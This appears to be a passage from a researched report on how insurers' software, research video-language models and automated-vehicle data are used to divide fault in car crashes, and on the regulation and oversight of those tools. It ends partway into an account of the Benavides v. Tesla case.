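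Pell is 100% at fault and Costa 0%. The wet road does not change this, because section 3 requires insurers to disregard weather, road conditions and visibility. The brake light does not change it either, because section 6 does not mention it.

Anyone can read the rules and look for grounds to contest that result. If Costa was reversing, section 19 puts all the fault on Costa. If Costa had just cut in from the next lane, Pell's insurer could point to section 10, which puts all the fault on a driver who changes lanes. If two rules apply to a two-car crash, and one makes a driver wholly at fault and the other not at fault, section 4 sets that driver's share at 50%. Insurers must apply the ordinary law of fault instead of the rules if the police charge Costa with drunk driving over the crash (section 20) or if no rule describes the crash (section 5).

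The table can produce strange results. Suppose Hale ran a red light and collided with Ruiz, who was turning left from the opposite direction. Section 15 puts 100% on Hale for disobeying the signal, and section 12 puts 100% on Ruiz for turning left into another car's path. Read literally, both apply and each driver ends up with 50%, so running a red light counts for no more than making the turn. In a chain of three moving cars, section 9 puts 0% on the first driver and 50% on the second for the collision between them, and leaves the other 50% unassigned. Lo Cicero's *Chain Reaction Collisions in Loss Transfer May Require a Leapfrog of Logic* describes a 2017 court decision in a dispute between two insurers over that section. The front vehicle in a chain of three moving vehicles had hit a fourth, stationary one, and it was arguable whether section 9 or the ordinary law applied.

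Suppose the same crash happened in Texas, where Pell's insurer uses Liability Navigator. The adjuster chooses a rear-end collision and uploads both statements. The software might look for answers about Costa's braking, the brake lights and the distance between the cars. It might then return a range of 10% to 20% fault for Costa, with the broken light as the main point against Costa and the wet road as the main point against Pell. These details are invented, because Verisk doesn't publish its questions or sample scores for a crash like this. If the adjuster settles on 20%, Costa gets $8,000. In Virginia, which still has contributory negligence, Costa would get nothing at 20% fault.

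Small errors in the statement can change the range. If Costa speaks Spanish, a one-letter error could turn "estaba parado" ("I was stopped") into "estaba parando" ("I was stopping"), and an adjuster could easily consider a car that was still braking more at fault than one that had already stopped. The error would not matter under Ontario's section 6, which treats both cars alike.

In Ontario, Costa can look up section 6 and check that the insurer applied it. Ontario's Insurance Act also lets injured people contest the insurer's determination, according to Law Times' *Fault determination rules*. In Texas, Costa gets an offer and perhaps a sentence of explanation. The extracted answers, the range and the list of strong and weak points stay in the insurer's file. Verisk tells insurers that this record will be ready for internal quality checks, a regulator's examination or an allegation of bad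 faith, so Costa's most likely way to see it is to start a legal dispute. Shift's brochure promises "transparency to support customer interactions" under the heading of policyholder experience, but Costa is not a policyholder of Pell's insurer.

The software can consider factors that Ontario's table leaves out. If Costa had slammed on the brakes to frighten Pell, most people would want that to count, but section 6 doesn't consider it. Ontario accepts some loss of accuracy in unusual cases so that both drivers can predict and check the answer. A company could in principle offer both by publishing its questions and weights, but neither Verisk nor Shift does.

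### How insurers dispute fault with each other

Costa could also claim on their own policy, if it covers collisions. Costa's insurer would pay for the repairs and then try to recover the money from Pell's insurer, a process called subrogation. If the two companies disagree about fault, they usually go to Arbitration Forums, a not-for-profit organisation that insurers founded in 1943. According to *Arbitration Forums Inc. Careers*, a profile on the jobs site Monster, members give up the right to sue each other over these disputes and accept binding arbitration. Members pay no subscription, and the organisation's income comes mainly from filing fees.

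Arbitration Forums' *About Us* reports 1.1 million arbitration disputes and 2.3 million subrogation demands for 2025, together worth almost $27 billion. (Verisk gives 1.2 million disputes and 2.4 million demands.) In 2008, Arbitration Forums resolved nearly 500,000 disputes, then a record, according to Insurance Journal's *Record $2.4 Billion in Inter-Company Claims Resolved By Arbitration Firm* (2009). Its president said at the time that disputes typically arose when each company believed its own customer was not at fault, or when the companies disagreed about the amount.

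Verisk says that insurers settle most disputes over vehicle damage in a call between the two companies, without going to an arbitrator, and markets the list of strong and weak points as preparation for that call. If the call fails, each side submits its evidence to an arbitrator: recorded statements, the police report, photographs, a diagram and repair estimates. Verisk sensibly warns adjusters against typing a summary of a statement and leaving the audio in another system, because the arbitrator then has only the adjuster's word for what the driver said.

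Drivers like Costa can't file a case, because membership is only for insurers and companies that insure themselves. Costa can argue with Pell's adjuster, complain to the state's insurance department, or sue Pell, which may not be worth the trouble over $2,000. An insurer with the same $2,000 at stake has a cheap forum, a trained negotiator and a written account of the weak points in its own case. The drivers' own insurers represent them to some extent, but a company handling thousands of these files can afford to give way on one. The two insurers could agree on 80/20 by phone without consulting Costa or Pell.

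### What the published figures measure

The only performance figures for these products come from the companies that sell them, and none measures how often the software is right. Verisk's main measure is "applied liability", which appears to mean how often the adjuster divides the fault instead of putting all of it on one driver. Verisk reports that this share rose from 4% to 32% in one client's study, which is presumably the source of the "8x improvement" in the 2026 brochure. Another Verisk article, *Why Liability Accuracy Is Becoming a Strategic Priority for CCOs*, reports a 20% increase in the frequency of applied liability. From 4%, that would be a rise to 4.8%, or to 24% if the increase is in percentage points. The articles don't reconcile the figures.

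Verisk attributes the jump to busy adjusters who, to save time, assign the whole loss to their own customer, pay the claim and close the file. Its example is a driver who turns left, crosses three lanes safely and gets hit in the fourth by someone who had a clear view and time to react. Verisk thinks the fault should be split 70/30 or 60/40, but that adjusters often record it as 100/0. If so, the software corrects an injustice to the turning driver.

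The same jump would also appear if the software found shared fault where there was none. Suppose an insurer handles 100 claims of $10,000 each, and the software assigns the claimant 20% of the fault in the 28 extra files. The insurer pays out $56,000 less, whether or not those 28 claimants did anything wrong. Shift's headline figure, a 1.5% saving on indemnity (the money an insurer pays out on claims), has the same problem, because the saving could come from catching mistakes or from making them.

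An outside test would not be hard to design. Experienced adjusters could divide the fault in a sample of closed files without seeing the software's range, and a researcher could check how often their figure fell within it. The software could also be compared with arbitrators' awards, which probably number hundreds of thousands a year. These cover only cases that insurers couldn't settle, but arbitrators have no stake in the outcome. A test for bias would compare the software's errors across groups, such as drivers who gave statements in English and those who gave them in Spanish. No such test of Liability Navigator or of Shift's agents appears to be public.

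Figures on unpaid claims provide little evidence about the software's effects because they don't separate claims handled with software from the rest. Car insurers paid nothing on 45% of the liability and medical claims they resolved in 2025, according to a Wall Street Journal analysis reported by CLM, an association for claims professionals. Weiss Ratings' *Large Auto Insurers in New York Closed Nearly Half of Liability Claims* (2026) reports that the share of liability claims closed without payment in New York rose from 33.6% in 2005 to 48.6% in 2025, an increase that has many possible causes.

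Insurers reply that claims close unpaid for many reasons other than denial, but they cannot say how many close for each reason. *APCIA Says Claims Data Standards in Works to Better Combat Criticism* (Hemenway, 2026) reports that David Bell, who chairs a trade association of American insurers, admitted that this has left the industry on the defensive. Insurers have no consistent definitions for the outcome of a claim, and the association is now writing a standard template. Until insurers record how many payments they reduce because of the claimant's own fault, outsiders can't see whether the software changes that number.

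### Consistency, savings and the adjuster who decides

Insurers have a reasonable case for these tools. Verisk expects about a quarter of adjusters to retire within five years, and cites industry estimates that reviewing a file by hand takes about 80 minutes. New adjusters working across several states can apply the wrong negligence rule, and so wrongly deny or grant a payment. With the software, an adjuster with two years' experience answers the same questions as one with twenty, so two drivers in similar crashes are more likely to get similar answers. The adjuster still makes the decision, and has a written record to justify it.

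Consistency is useful, but a program can consistently overstate the fault of drivers with a broken brake light. That error could be harder to notice than one adjuster's mistake, because every adjuster would get the same odd result and it would look like company practice. If Costa's and Pell's insurers use the same product, the call between them won't catch the error either.

Critics mainly suspect that insurers buy these tools to pay less. Verisk does little to dispel this suspicion when it tells prospective buyers that subrogation is the only place where claims departments make money and that "everywhere else is loss". That doesn't show that anyone tuned the ranges in insurers' favour. Insurers are on both sides of subrogation disputes, so a range that was too hard on claimants would hurt an insurer whenever its own customer was the claimant. This incentive gives less protection to an injured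 person with no insurer behind the claim.

A second worry is that software trained on old decisions will repeat their flaws. For Liability Navigator, this applies more clearly to the price of an injury than to the fault split, because the software estimates the price from the insurer's own settlement history. If an insurer used to settle cheaply with people who had no lawyer, its history would make low offers to such people look normal.

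Some doubts come from lawyers on the insurers' side. Deimeke and Mueller, defence lawyers in motor cases, warn in *Artificial Intelligence is Changing Auto Accident Claims* that speed "is simply not the same as accuracy". They don't discuss fault splits in particular, but their point that AI can't interview a witness applies there too, because a program that extracts answers from a recording can't ask follow-up questions.

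The key question then is whether the adjuster really decides. Minutes published by the NAIC (2026), the association of US state insurance regulators, record an August meeting at which Edin Imsirovic of AM Best, which rates insurers' finances, discussed claim summaries that AI prepares for adjusters. Imsirovic said that the reviewer needs enough information, time and authority to question the result, and that a company should be able to give an example of a person who challenged a result, changed it or stopped the process. When asked what companies say about oversight, Imsirovic answered that they most consistently say a human is in the loop. Companies mostly said this in conversation, and Imsirovic had not seen much documentation of it.

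An insurer could report the percentage of files in which adjusters settle outside the software's suggested range. A percentage close to zero would suggest either that the software is very good or that the adjusters have stopped checking it, and reviewing a sample of the files would show which.

### What American regulators require

The states regulate insurance in the United States, and they have mostly coordinated on AI through a model bulletin that NAIC adopted in December 2023. By 1 May 2026, 24 states and the District of Columbia had adopted it, according to a list from NAIC (2026), while California, Colorado, New York and Texas had issued their own rules or guidance. According to Crowell & Moring's *NAIC Intensifies AI Regulatory Focus* (2026), the bulletin makes clear that existing insurance laws apply to AI and sets out expectations for governance, documentation, testing and the oversight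 of outside suppliers. InsuranceNewsNet's *NAIC regulators to pilot an AI evaluation tool for insurer conduct exams* notes that the bulletin is guidance, not a model law or regulation. It helps an examiner question an insurer about Liability Navigator, but it doesn't entitle Costa to see the range.

The NAIC is also developing a standard set of questions for examiners, the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement. Twelve states began a pilot in March 2026, and the working group planned to adopt the final version at the association's national meeting in November. *NAIC Spring 2026 Meeting* (Silverstein, 2026) reports that a separate group has been discussing a framework for companies that supply data and models. That framework could matter more than the supplement for fault splits, because an insurer that buys its ranges from Verisk may know little more than the claimant about how the software produces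 them.

Regulators disagree about going further. Doug Ommen, Iowa's insurance commissioner, has said the next step may be premature and wants to learn first what insurers are doing. Peter Kochenburger, a law professor who represents consumers at NAIC, objects that consumers lack rights over the use of AI in underwriting and claims. InsuranceNewsNet's *Regulators split as NAIC group weighs AI rules for insurers* reports both views.

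Florida nearly gave claimants more protection. The Florida Legislature's *CS/CS/HB 527* (2026) would have barred insurers from reducing or denying a claim solely on the basis of an AI system. A qualified person would have had to analyse the facts and the policy independently of the software and check the accuracy of its output. Read literally, "reduce a claim payment" covers a deduction for the claimant's own fault. Adjusters who followed the bill would have formed a view of Costa's share before looking at the suggested range, which is about the best protection against simply accepting it.

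The bill's disclosure duty was weaker. Denial letters would have had to include contact details and a statement that AI was not the only factor, according to *Daily Legislative Brief from March 4, 2026* (2026) by AIF, a business lobby that opposed the bill. Costa would have learned from such a statement that a person was involved, but not what the software proposed or why. The bill died in the Senate's Rules Committee on 13 March 2026, according to the Florida Senate's *Mandatory Human Reviews of Insurance Claim Denials* (2026).

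California's insurance department has asked insurers how they use AI, who oversees it and what they buy from outside suppliers, with answers due by 30 December 2026. It will hold a public workshop on 15 December. Insurance Journal's *California Seeks Insurer Input on AI Use, Public Workshop Planned* (2026) reports that the answers will help the department judge whether it needs new consumer safeguards or transparency standards. For a driver in Costa's position, the most useful standard would require the insurer to send, along with its offer, the facts it relied on and the range the software proposed.

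## Models that watch crash video and divide responsibility

Verisk's and Shift's products work from statements and reports, so a driver's wrong answer can change the suggested split. Several research groups have recently tried to reach a verdict from dashcam footage, which records the crash itself. They use multimodal language models, which take images or video as well as text. Most groups fine-tune an existing model, training it further on examples of one task.

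Three systems from 2026 give different kinds of verdict. Zhou and Zhang's AITP ("Artificial Intelligence Traffic Police") names the road user who is mainly responsible, or finds two of them equally responsible. Tamura and Shin's model assigns a percentage of the responsibility to the filming car and the rest to the other party. *Traffic Accident Liability Determination* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2026) presents TrafficRAG, which is built around Chinese law and writes a report with percentages, reasons and citations.

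### From footage to verdict

Zhou and Zhang trained AITP in four stages, starting from Qwen3-VL, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The first stage used clips of ordinary driving to teach the model what normal traffic looks like. The second used crashes, and the model had to detect whether a collision happened, its type, the frame in which it began and its location in the picture. In the third stage, the model learned to describe a crash, explain its cause and suggest how the drivers could have avoided it.

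Only the fourth training stage included verdicts on responsibility. It used 1,000 clips and took 15 minutes on one graphics processor, while the first three stages took seven hours on eight processors. Its main purpose was to restore the model's ability to follow instructions about answer format, which the earlier training had weakened.

Suppose Ruiz submits dashcam footage of the crash with Hale. AITP answers a fixed series of questions about the clip, in roughly the order it was trained on them. It first checks whether an accident happened, and stops if it finds none. Otherwise it identifies the type of accident and the first frame of the collision, draws boxes around the vehicles, and writes down the facts, the cause and some advice. The program then converts the model's description into a list of numbers, compares this with similar lists for each clause of the traffic regulations, and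 adds the closest clauses to the prompt before the model gives its verdict.

In one step, Tamura and Shin's model takes ten frames and some text and returns the party mainly responsible, the type of the other party, a short reason and two percentages that add up to 100.

TrafficRAG divides the work between two models. The first watches the video and describes it in four parts: the scene, the participants, the sequence of their actions, and anything relevant to liability. The system uses this description to search two collections, one of 265 legal provisions and one of 671 past cases with their outcomes, matching on both shared words and similar meaning. It then scores pairs of one provision and one case, and keeps those that fit the facts and are consistent on liability. The second model, Qwen3-Max, writes the report from the description and these pairs.

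Qwen3-Max isn't given the video, so if the description puts Ruiz in the wrong lane, nothing later in the process is likely to correct it. Li and colleagues list such errors among the system's limitations. In *CrashSight*, Gan, Ma and colleagues had a large model draft descriptions of 250 crashes filmed by roadside cameras. Human annotators had to substantially correct nearly 90% of the drafts, often because the model had invented the direction a vehicle came from or the lane it was in. TrafficRAG's first model is smaller but was trained in this kind of description, so it may do better. Even so, by Li and colleagues' own measure, almost one in five factual claims in the finished reports had no support in the accident facts or the retrieved documents.

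Some facts are missing from the footage. A camera in Ruiz's car films the traffic light facing Ruiz, but not Ruiz's indicator or the light facing Hale. Ruiz's 30% share is based on a failure to signal, which the video wouldn't show, although the car might have logged it.

### Noticing that there was a crash

Zhou and Zhang tested AITP on 5,254 clips, of which about 2,000 showed no accident. AITP's answer matched the label on 72.2% of the accident clips. The best of the four general models reached 33.8%, and Qwen3-VL without the extra training reached 19.0%. All four were fairly small open models, so the test doesn't show how AITP compares with the leading commercial ones.

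Most of this gap comes from failures to detect the crash. According to Zhou and Zhang, the general models often answered that there had been no accident when there was one. This also explains why they scored between 97% and 99% on the clips without accidents. AITP's accuracy on accident clips rose with each stage of training, including the stages that didn't involve verdicts.

The more elaborate parts of the system did little to improve its verdicts. Asking the model the questions one at a time reduced false alarms but left accuracy on accident clips at 72.2%, the same as when it gave a verdict directly. Retrieving the law raised accuracy to 72.7%, or about 18 more clips judged correctly. Accuracy also rose by half a percentage point on clips without an accident, where there was no legal question to settle, so better legal reasoning may not explain the gain.

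Retrieval changes the explanation the blamed person receives. In one example, Qwen3-VL and AITP both assign a pedestrian the main responsibility, but only AITP cites Article 62 of the traffic law, on where and how pedestrians may cross. The pedestrian can look up the article and argue that there was no crossing nearby and the road seemed clear.

The score may also be inflated. Zhou and Zhang define it as the accuracy of the predicted responsibility category, with three candidate answers for each clip. If it checks only the category, an answer that blames the pedestrian when the label blames the car would count as correct.

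On clips without an accident, AITP was right 81.2% of the time. Its only other possible answers were that somebody was mainly responsible or that two road users shared responsibility, so it blamed someone for a crash that never happened in nearly one in five of these clips. Zhou and Zhang think the model became more sensitive to danger and mistook near misses for collisions. Their published counts imply that all 1,000 clips in the last stage of training came from accident collections. If so, "no accident" was never the right answer in that stage, which may have contributed to the errors.

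They call the trade-off acceptable because missing a real accident is usually worse than a false alarm. That is reasonable for a system that sends an ambulance, but for one that assigns blame, it depends on where the clips come from. An insurer mostly receives footage of real collisions, but a city might run the model on its traffic cameras. If one clip in 100 showed a crash, 10,000 clips would yield about 72 correct verdicts on real crashes and about 1,860 verdicts on crashes that did not happen.

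### Who wrote the answers

People labelled AITP's clips by an odd standard. A road user with more than 70% of the fault gets the label "main responsibility", while two road users who each have roughly 50–60% of the fault get "share responsibility equally". Two parties can't both have more than 50%. Perhaps the second band means any split from 50/50 to 60/40, but then a 65/35 split has no label.

Zhou and Zhang present these bands as consistent with official standards for determining fault. They cite *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018), which reports surveys of American volunteers recruited online. The volunteers read invented stories about a car that kills a pedestrian while two drivers, human or computer, share control of it. They then rated on a 100-point scale how blameworthy each driver was and how much each had caused the death.

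These ratings are not shares of fault, and they don't have to add up to 100. When two human drivers both failed to steer away, their average ratings were 73.5 and 74.0, so under AITP's first band both would be mainly responsible. Awad and colleagues studied whether people blame a machine less than a human for the same mistake, and found that people do when both have made one. The researchers did not propose a legal standard for dividing fault.

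A language model wrote Tamura and Shin's labels using MM-AU, a public collection of dashcam accidents with written notes on each one. It received eight frames from each clip and all the notes. The fine-tuned model matched the reference exactly in 79.1% of test cases, and GPT-5 in 38.5%.

An exact match may have little to do with the crash. The labelling model might habitually answer 70/30 where others would answer 75/25, and a model trained on its labels will learn to do the same. Tamura and Shin acknowledge that fine-tuning "substantially anchors the model to the specific percentage values" in the training data. GPT-5 had no such training, but it came within 10 points of the reference in 79.1% of cases and identified the same main party in 89.0%.

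When GPT-5 and the reference differ, we can't tell from the score which is right. In one of Tamura and Shin's examples, the filming car runs into trouble behind a motorcycle that slows abruptly. GPT-5 assigns most of the fault to the motorcycle, while the reference assigns most of it to the car for following too closely. No traffic officer was asked to judge the case, though one might well agree with the reference.

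Tamura and Shin do not state the size of their test set, but it appears to be 91 clips. The figures 79.1% and 38.5% are 72 and 35 out of 91, and every other percentage in their results matches a whole number out of 91. No smaller set fits both figures, though a multiple of 91 would. With 91 clips, a measured rate of 79.1% exact matches is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 70% to 86%. GPT-5's rate is well outside that range, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference between the models. Pedestrians appear in only 7% of the dataset, which would be about six test clips, too few to show how the model treats them.

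Other groups have given people a larger part in the labelling. Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Interpretable Traffic Responsibility from Dashcam Video via Legal Multi-Agent Reasoning*, built a dataset called C-TRAIL from about 1,000 MM-AU clips. A language model first proposed one of six responsibility patterns for each crash, and annotators with driving experience and basic legal knowledge then checked and revised its choice. Annotators who see the proposal first may be inclined to accept it. *DispatchRAG* (2026) avoided this problem by having people label 500 clips from the same collection without seeing any model's output. Those labels concern the emergency response, but the same method would work for fault.

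*CADD* (Shen and Wu, 2025), a dataset of 792 dashcam clips from Chinese websites, probably has the most careful labels. Three trained annotators judged each clip separately, and traffic police experts settled disagreements. However, Shen and Wu left out ambiguous crashes, and their labels allow only "full fault" or "no fault". A model trained on CADD would therefore have no training examples like Ruiz's case, where both drivers did something wrong.

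The filming driver is blameless in 73.6% of CADD's clips, perhaps because people prefer to post crashes that were somebody else's fault. Shen and Wu call this distribution balanced, but a program that always cleared the filming driver would be right 73.6% of the time. In *CAViAR*, Garg, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested several models on 2,249 crash videos that people had labelled. The models did much worse at identifying who was at fault when the researchers allowed for this kind of imbalance.

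### How much of the verdict comes from the video

Tamura and Shin also tested their model without video frames. Its average error rose from 4.9 to 35.1 points, and they conclude that the video carries information about responsibility that text can't replace. But the version without frames had only a description of the scene, so it also lacked the written notes on the accident's cause and how to prevent it. They did not test the model with the notes about the cause but no video.

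C-TRAIL comes closer to that test. Yang and Zhang's system reached 81.4% accuracy from the human-written accident text alone, and 82.3% when a machine-written description of the video was added. The full system reached 86.4%, but most of the further gain came from looking up laws and cases and from splitting the judge's work into three roles, all of which the same model performed. With a cruder video component, the full system reached only 76.3%, less than with the text alone.

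When the video description conflicts with the text on a core fact, such as which way a car was going, the system follows the text. This makes sense for a research dataset, because the people who wrote the text were careful and had no stake in the crash. In a real claim, Ruiz and Hale would write different texts, and whoever supplied the account of the cause would largely decide the case before the model processed any video.

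*CrashSight* gives a better idea of what models can get from footage. Gan and colleagues gave models a few frames and asked multiple-choice questions, including some on the main cause of the crash and on traffic violations. On those questions, human experts scored 94.5%, the best fine-tuned model 83.9%, and the best model without special training 71.3%. These models were also small, and choosing among four answers is easier than dividing fault into percentages.

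### What past cases add

Li and colleagues measured TrafficRAG's mean absolute error with and without its two collections:

| What the report was based on, besides the description | Mean absolute error (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 31.81 |
| Legal provisions | 23.58 |
| Past cases | 15.69 |
| Both | 10.36 |
| Both, keeping only pairs that agree | 5.48 |

Past cases helped about twice as much as the law, probably because traffic rules specify what drivers must do but rarely how much fault each breach carries. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, a car door opens into the path of a cyclist. The law can establish that the person who opened the door did wrong, but knowing what officials decided in similar crashes helps determine whether the cyclist should bear 0% or 20% of the fault. This may also be why retrieval did so little for AITP, which searched only regulations and didn't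 have to produce a percentage.

Gemini 3.1 Pro's mean error in the same comparison was 7.31 points, and DeepSeek-V3.2's was 10.74. Li and colleagues do not make clear whether these models also had retrieved documents. If they didn't, Gemini came within two points of TrafficRAG without precedents, and the 31.81 would reflect one weak setup more than a need for past cases.

The dataset's 1,584 crashes include the training and validation cases, so the scores come from only some of them. The labels are partly machine-made, because annotators revised model-drafted descriptions before completing a reference report that included the division of liability.

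Precedents introduce their own bias. Suppose that police in one province routinely gave cyclists 20% of the fault in door collisions, for riding too close to parked cars. TrafficRAG would find those cases and recommend 20% again, and its score would improve if the reference reports did the same. The case collection comes from public judicial documents, so it may also overrepresent crashes serious or disputed enough to reach a court. The first model's wording also determines which cases the search finds. If it writes that the cyclist "swerved", the search is likely to return cases about swerving cyclists.

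The law collection has gaps too. Li and colleagues drew their 265 provisions from the Road Traffic Safety Law and its implementing regulations. *An Ontology-Guided Multi-Anchor Graph Retrieval Framework for Traffic Legal Liability Determination* (2026) lists six sources that together define traffic accident liability in China, including the procedure for handling accidents and the Supreme Court's interpretation on damages. MLex (2026) reported in August that China's legislature was seeking comments on a revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law, including changes on distracted driving and electric bicycles. Li and colleagues mark each provision with the period in which it is valid, but a past case decided under an old rule could still supply the percentage.

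Still, the blamed person can dispute whether a precedent applies. The cyclist could read the case behind the 20% and point out that its rider was on the pavement, or had no lights. A percentage that comes from a model's training is much harder to dispute. TrafficRAG's citations need checking, though. Li and colleagues count a report as legally sound if it cites at least one of the correct provisions and reaches the correct conclusion, and 77.3% of the reports passed.

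### An average error of five points

TrafficRAG had a mean error of 5.48 points, and Tamura and Shin's model had a mean error of 4.9. The other published figures for Tamura and Shin's model rule out the possibility that most of its verdicts were off by about five points.

That model was exactly right in 79.1% of cases, within 10 points in 90.1% and within 20 in 95.6%. So 11% of cases had errors of up to 10 points, and 5.5% had errors between 10 and 20. Together, these errors account for at most 2.2 points of the 4.9-point average error. The other 2.7 points must come from the remaining 4.4% of cases, which is four of the 91 in the test set. The average error in those four is therefore at least 60 points, enough to assign 80% of the fault to a driver who had 20%.

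Li and colleagues report only the mean for TrafficRAG, so we can't tell whether its errors are similar. Suppose the program is always five points off. Under a 50% bar, if Ruiz's correct share is 46% and the program returns 51%, Ruiz loses $21,600 of the $40,000. If the correct share is 52% and the program returns 47%, Hale's insurer pays $21,200 that it doesn't owe.

Errors that cancel out on average can still cost claimants money. Suppose Ruiz's correct share is 50%, in a state with a 51% bar. If the program is equally likely to return 45% or 55%, Ruiz gets either $22,000 or nothing, which averages $11,000 instead of the correct $20,000. Juries often assign claimants a 50% share, as Best and Donohue's study showed.

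AITP's verdicts are too coarse for these rules. If "share responsibility equally" covers splits up to 60/40, the same verdict could apply to a claimant who is 50% at fault and recovers half their damages under the 51% bar, and to one who is 60% at fault and recovers nothing.

### What the researchers would allow

Tamura and Shin give the firmest warning, ruling out automated legal and insurance decisions. One reason is that the labels ignore the law of any particular country, so it is hard to separate what a driver caused from what the driver is legally responsible for. The model also has no measurements of speed, braking or reaction time, and it is designed mainly for crashes between two parties. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Crash Causation Chain Inference* (Dai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoids some of these problems by using the files of in-depth crash investigations, but few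 minor collisions are investigated that thoroughly.

Li and colleagues call TrafficRAG a "legal assistance prototype" and write that a person must review its reports before they have any legal validity. Gan and colleagues ask readers to treat their fault labels as expert judgements of what the clip shows, rather than "absolute legal truth". Shen and Wu are less cautious, and suggest using models for automated insurance assessment and on-board accident adjudication after training them on CADD, whose labels leave out every crash with shared fault.

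All three systems give a human reviewer something to read, but a convincing explanation is weak evidence that the verdict is right. Zhou and Zhang had a language model grade explanations of accident causes. The explanations from Google's Gemma model scored higher than AITP's, 0.59 to 0.55, although Gemma's verdicts were right on fewer than 8% of the accident clips.

A reviewer would do better to check the steps that came before the explanation. AITP estimates the frame in which the collision began, and in 80% of test clips its estimate was within five frames of the correct one. At eight frames a second, five frames is about 0.6 seconds. A light can change from amber to red in that time, so in a case like Hale's the reviewer would have to find the moment of impact in the footage.

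## Crashes of automated vehicles, where one party holds the data

A reviewer can often get the moment of impact from the car instead of the footage. Nearly all new American cars have an event data recorder, which saves a few seconds of readings such as speed, braking and throttle position when a crash triggers it. If software was helping to drive, the car may also have stored what its cameras detected and what path the software planned. With these records, a reviewer could answer questions that a model watching dashcam video has to guess at. But the manufacturer, which may be partly to blame for the crash, designs the recording system and sometimes keeps the only usable copy of the data.

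### What the car records

The American standard for event data recorders dates from 2006 and covers the last five seconds before a crash, with two readings a second. At 25 m/s (about 56 mph), a car travels 12.5 metres between readings. In 2024 NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, extended the recording to 20 seconds and raised the rate to ten readings a second. The longer window should cover up to 95% of the stages of crossing an intersection. In Hale's case, the longer recording would probably show whether he or she slowed down for the light, but not its colour.

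Manufacturers objected that they would need more memory and more backup power. NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2026) gives them more time to comply. A quarter of each company's vehicles must meet the standard from September 2028 and all of them from September 2031, with later dates for small manufacturers. NHTSA estimated the cost at $0.87 to $2.20 per vehicle. The standard applies only to cars that have a recorder, and recorders are optional. NHTSA allowed the delay partly because some manufacturers might otherwise switch their recorders off.

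Under a 2015 federal law, the data in the recorder belong to the car's owner or lessee, and other people can get them only under listed exceptions. This helps a driver who wants to check an insurer's account of a crash, but a pedestrian hit by the car has to rely on the exceptions.

The data storage system for automated driving is a log with time-stamped entries that show whether a person or a computer was driving, which an event data recorder isn't designed to do. An engineers' group asked NHTSA to adopt a standard for such logs, but the agency declined because the request went beyond the rule it was amending. NHTSA is taking part in United Nations talks on a global regulation for automated driving that may cover these logs.

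### A formula for the car behind

Even with complete records, assigning blame requires a rule about what each driver should have done. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) proposed one, called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. They worked at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance technology. Because no car can always avoid being hit by others, they wanted a self-driving car that would never cause an accident. Their model expresses the legal duty to take reasonable care as equations.

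For two cars travelling in the same direction, the minimum safe distance is

d = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + a ρ)² / (2 b_min) − v_f² / (2 b_max)

or zero if this comes out negative. The symbols are:

- d: the distance from the front of the rear car to the back of the front car
- v_r and v_f: the speeds of the rear car and the front car
- ρ (rho): the rear driver's response time
- a: the most the rear car may accelerate during the response time
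- b_min: the least braking the rear car must then apply
- b_max: the hardest braking the rear driver has to expect from the front car

The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it starts to brake, assuming it speeds up during that time. The third is its braking distance from the speed it has reached by then. The last term subtracts the front car's braking distance.

Suppose Pell is following Costa and both are driving at 25 m/s. Pell's response time is 1 second, Pell may accelerate at 2 m/s² during that time, and Costa can be expected to brake at up to 8 m/s². If Pell must be able to brake at 4 m/s², the safe distance is 25 + 1 + 91.1 − 39.1, or about 78 metres. If Pell must be able to brake at 6 m/s², the third term falls to 60.8 and the safe distance is about 48 metres.

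Once the gap falls below the safe distance, Pell has one second to respond, and must then brake at b_min or harder until the gap is safe again. Being too close is not a fault in itself, but a driver who failed to make the required response is responsible for a crash. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a rear car that always responds properly will never hit the car in front, as long as the front car doesn't reverse or brake harder than b_max.

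Now suppose Pell has been following at a steady 60 metres, with no room to swerve, when Costa hits a fallen rock and stops almost instantly. Pell reacts after one second, brakes at 6 m/s² and needs about 77 metres to stop, so Pell hits Costa's car. With b_min set to 6, the gap was safe and Pell did everything the rules required, so Pell is blameless. Only Costa's car broke a limit, because it slowed far more sharply than 8 m/s². With b_min set to 4, Pell should have been braking since the gap fell below 78 metres, and is also responsible. In a more ordinary crash in which Costa brakes at 8 m/s² or less, Pell would be responsible under both settings, because a proper response would have prevented the collision.

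The response time matters too. If we cut it to half a second and keep b_min at 4, the safe distance drops to about 58 metres, so Pell's 60 metres is enough. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues would allow different values for computers, which usually react faster than people and can brake more effectively, so a person and a computer could drive identically and get different verdicts.

They think regulators should set the values, because the values determine what drivers may assume about each other. No single setting is correct, since expecting harder braking from the front car prevents more crashes but requires longer gaps. At the extreme, drivers would have to treat every car ahead as if it were standing still, and Pell would need to stay about 117 metres behind Costa. A manufacturer that chose its own values would be deciding when its own cars were at fault.

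The verdict for each driver is also only yes or no, so it does not give an insurer a fault split. In some crashes, nobody is found responsible. If a car swerves at the last moment around a stopped vehicle, the car behind may have no time to avoid hitting that vehicle. Under the model, the second driver was entitled to assume the first was keeping a safe distance. The first driver was not keeping a safe distance but was not in the collision, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues are unsure whether that driver can be blamed.

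The formula requires both cars' speeds and the distance between them over several seconds. An event data recorder mainly captures the car's own movements. The distance to other road users is in the driving software's data, which the manufacturer may hold.

### Benavides v. Tesla

On the evening of 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida. He was using Autopilot, which controls the car's speed and steering while the driver is supposed to supervise. McGee dropped his phone and bent down to get it. The car ran a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22 and standing by the Tahoe, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

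Angulo and the Benavides family settled with McGee and sued Tesla, which blamed McGee alone. Before the trial, Tesla said the crash "was caused by a distracted driver" (Fortune, 2025).

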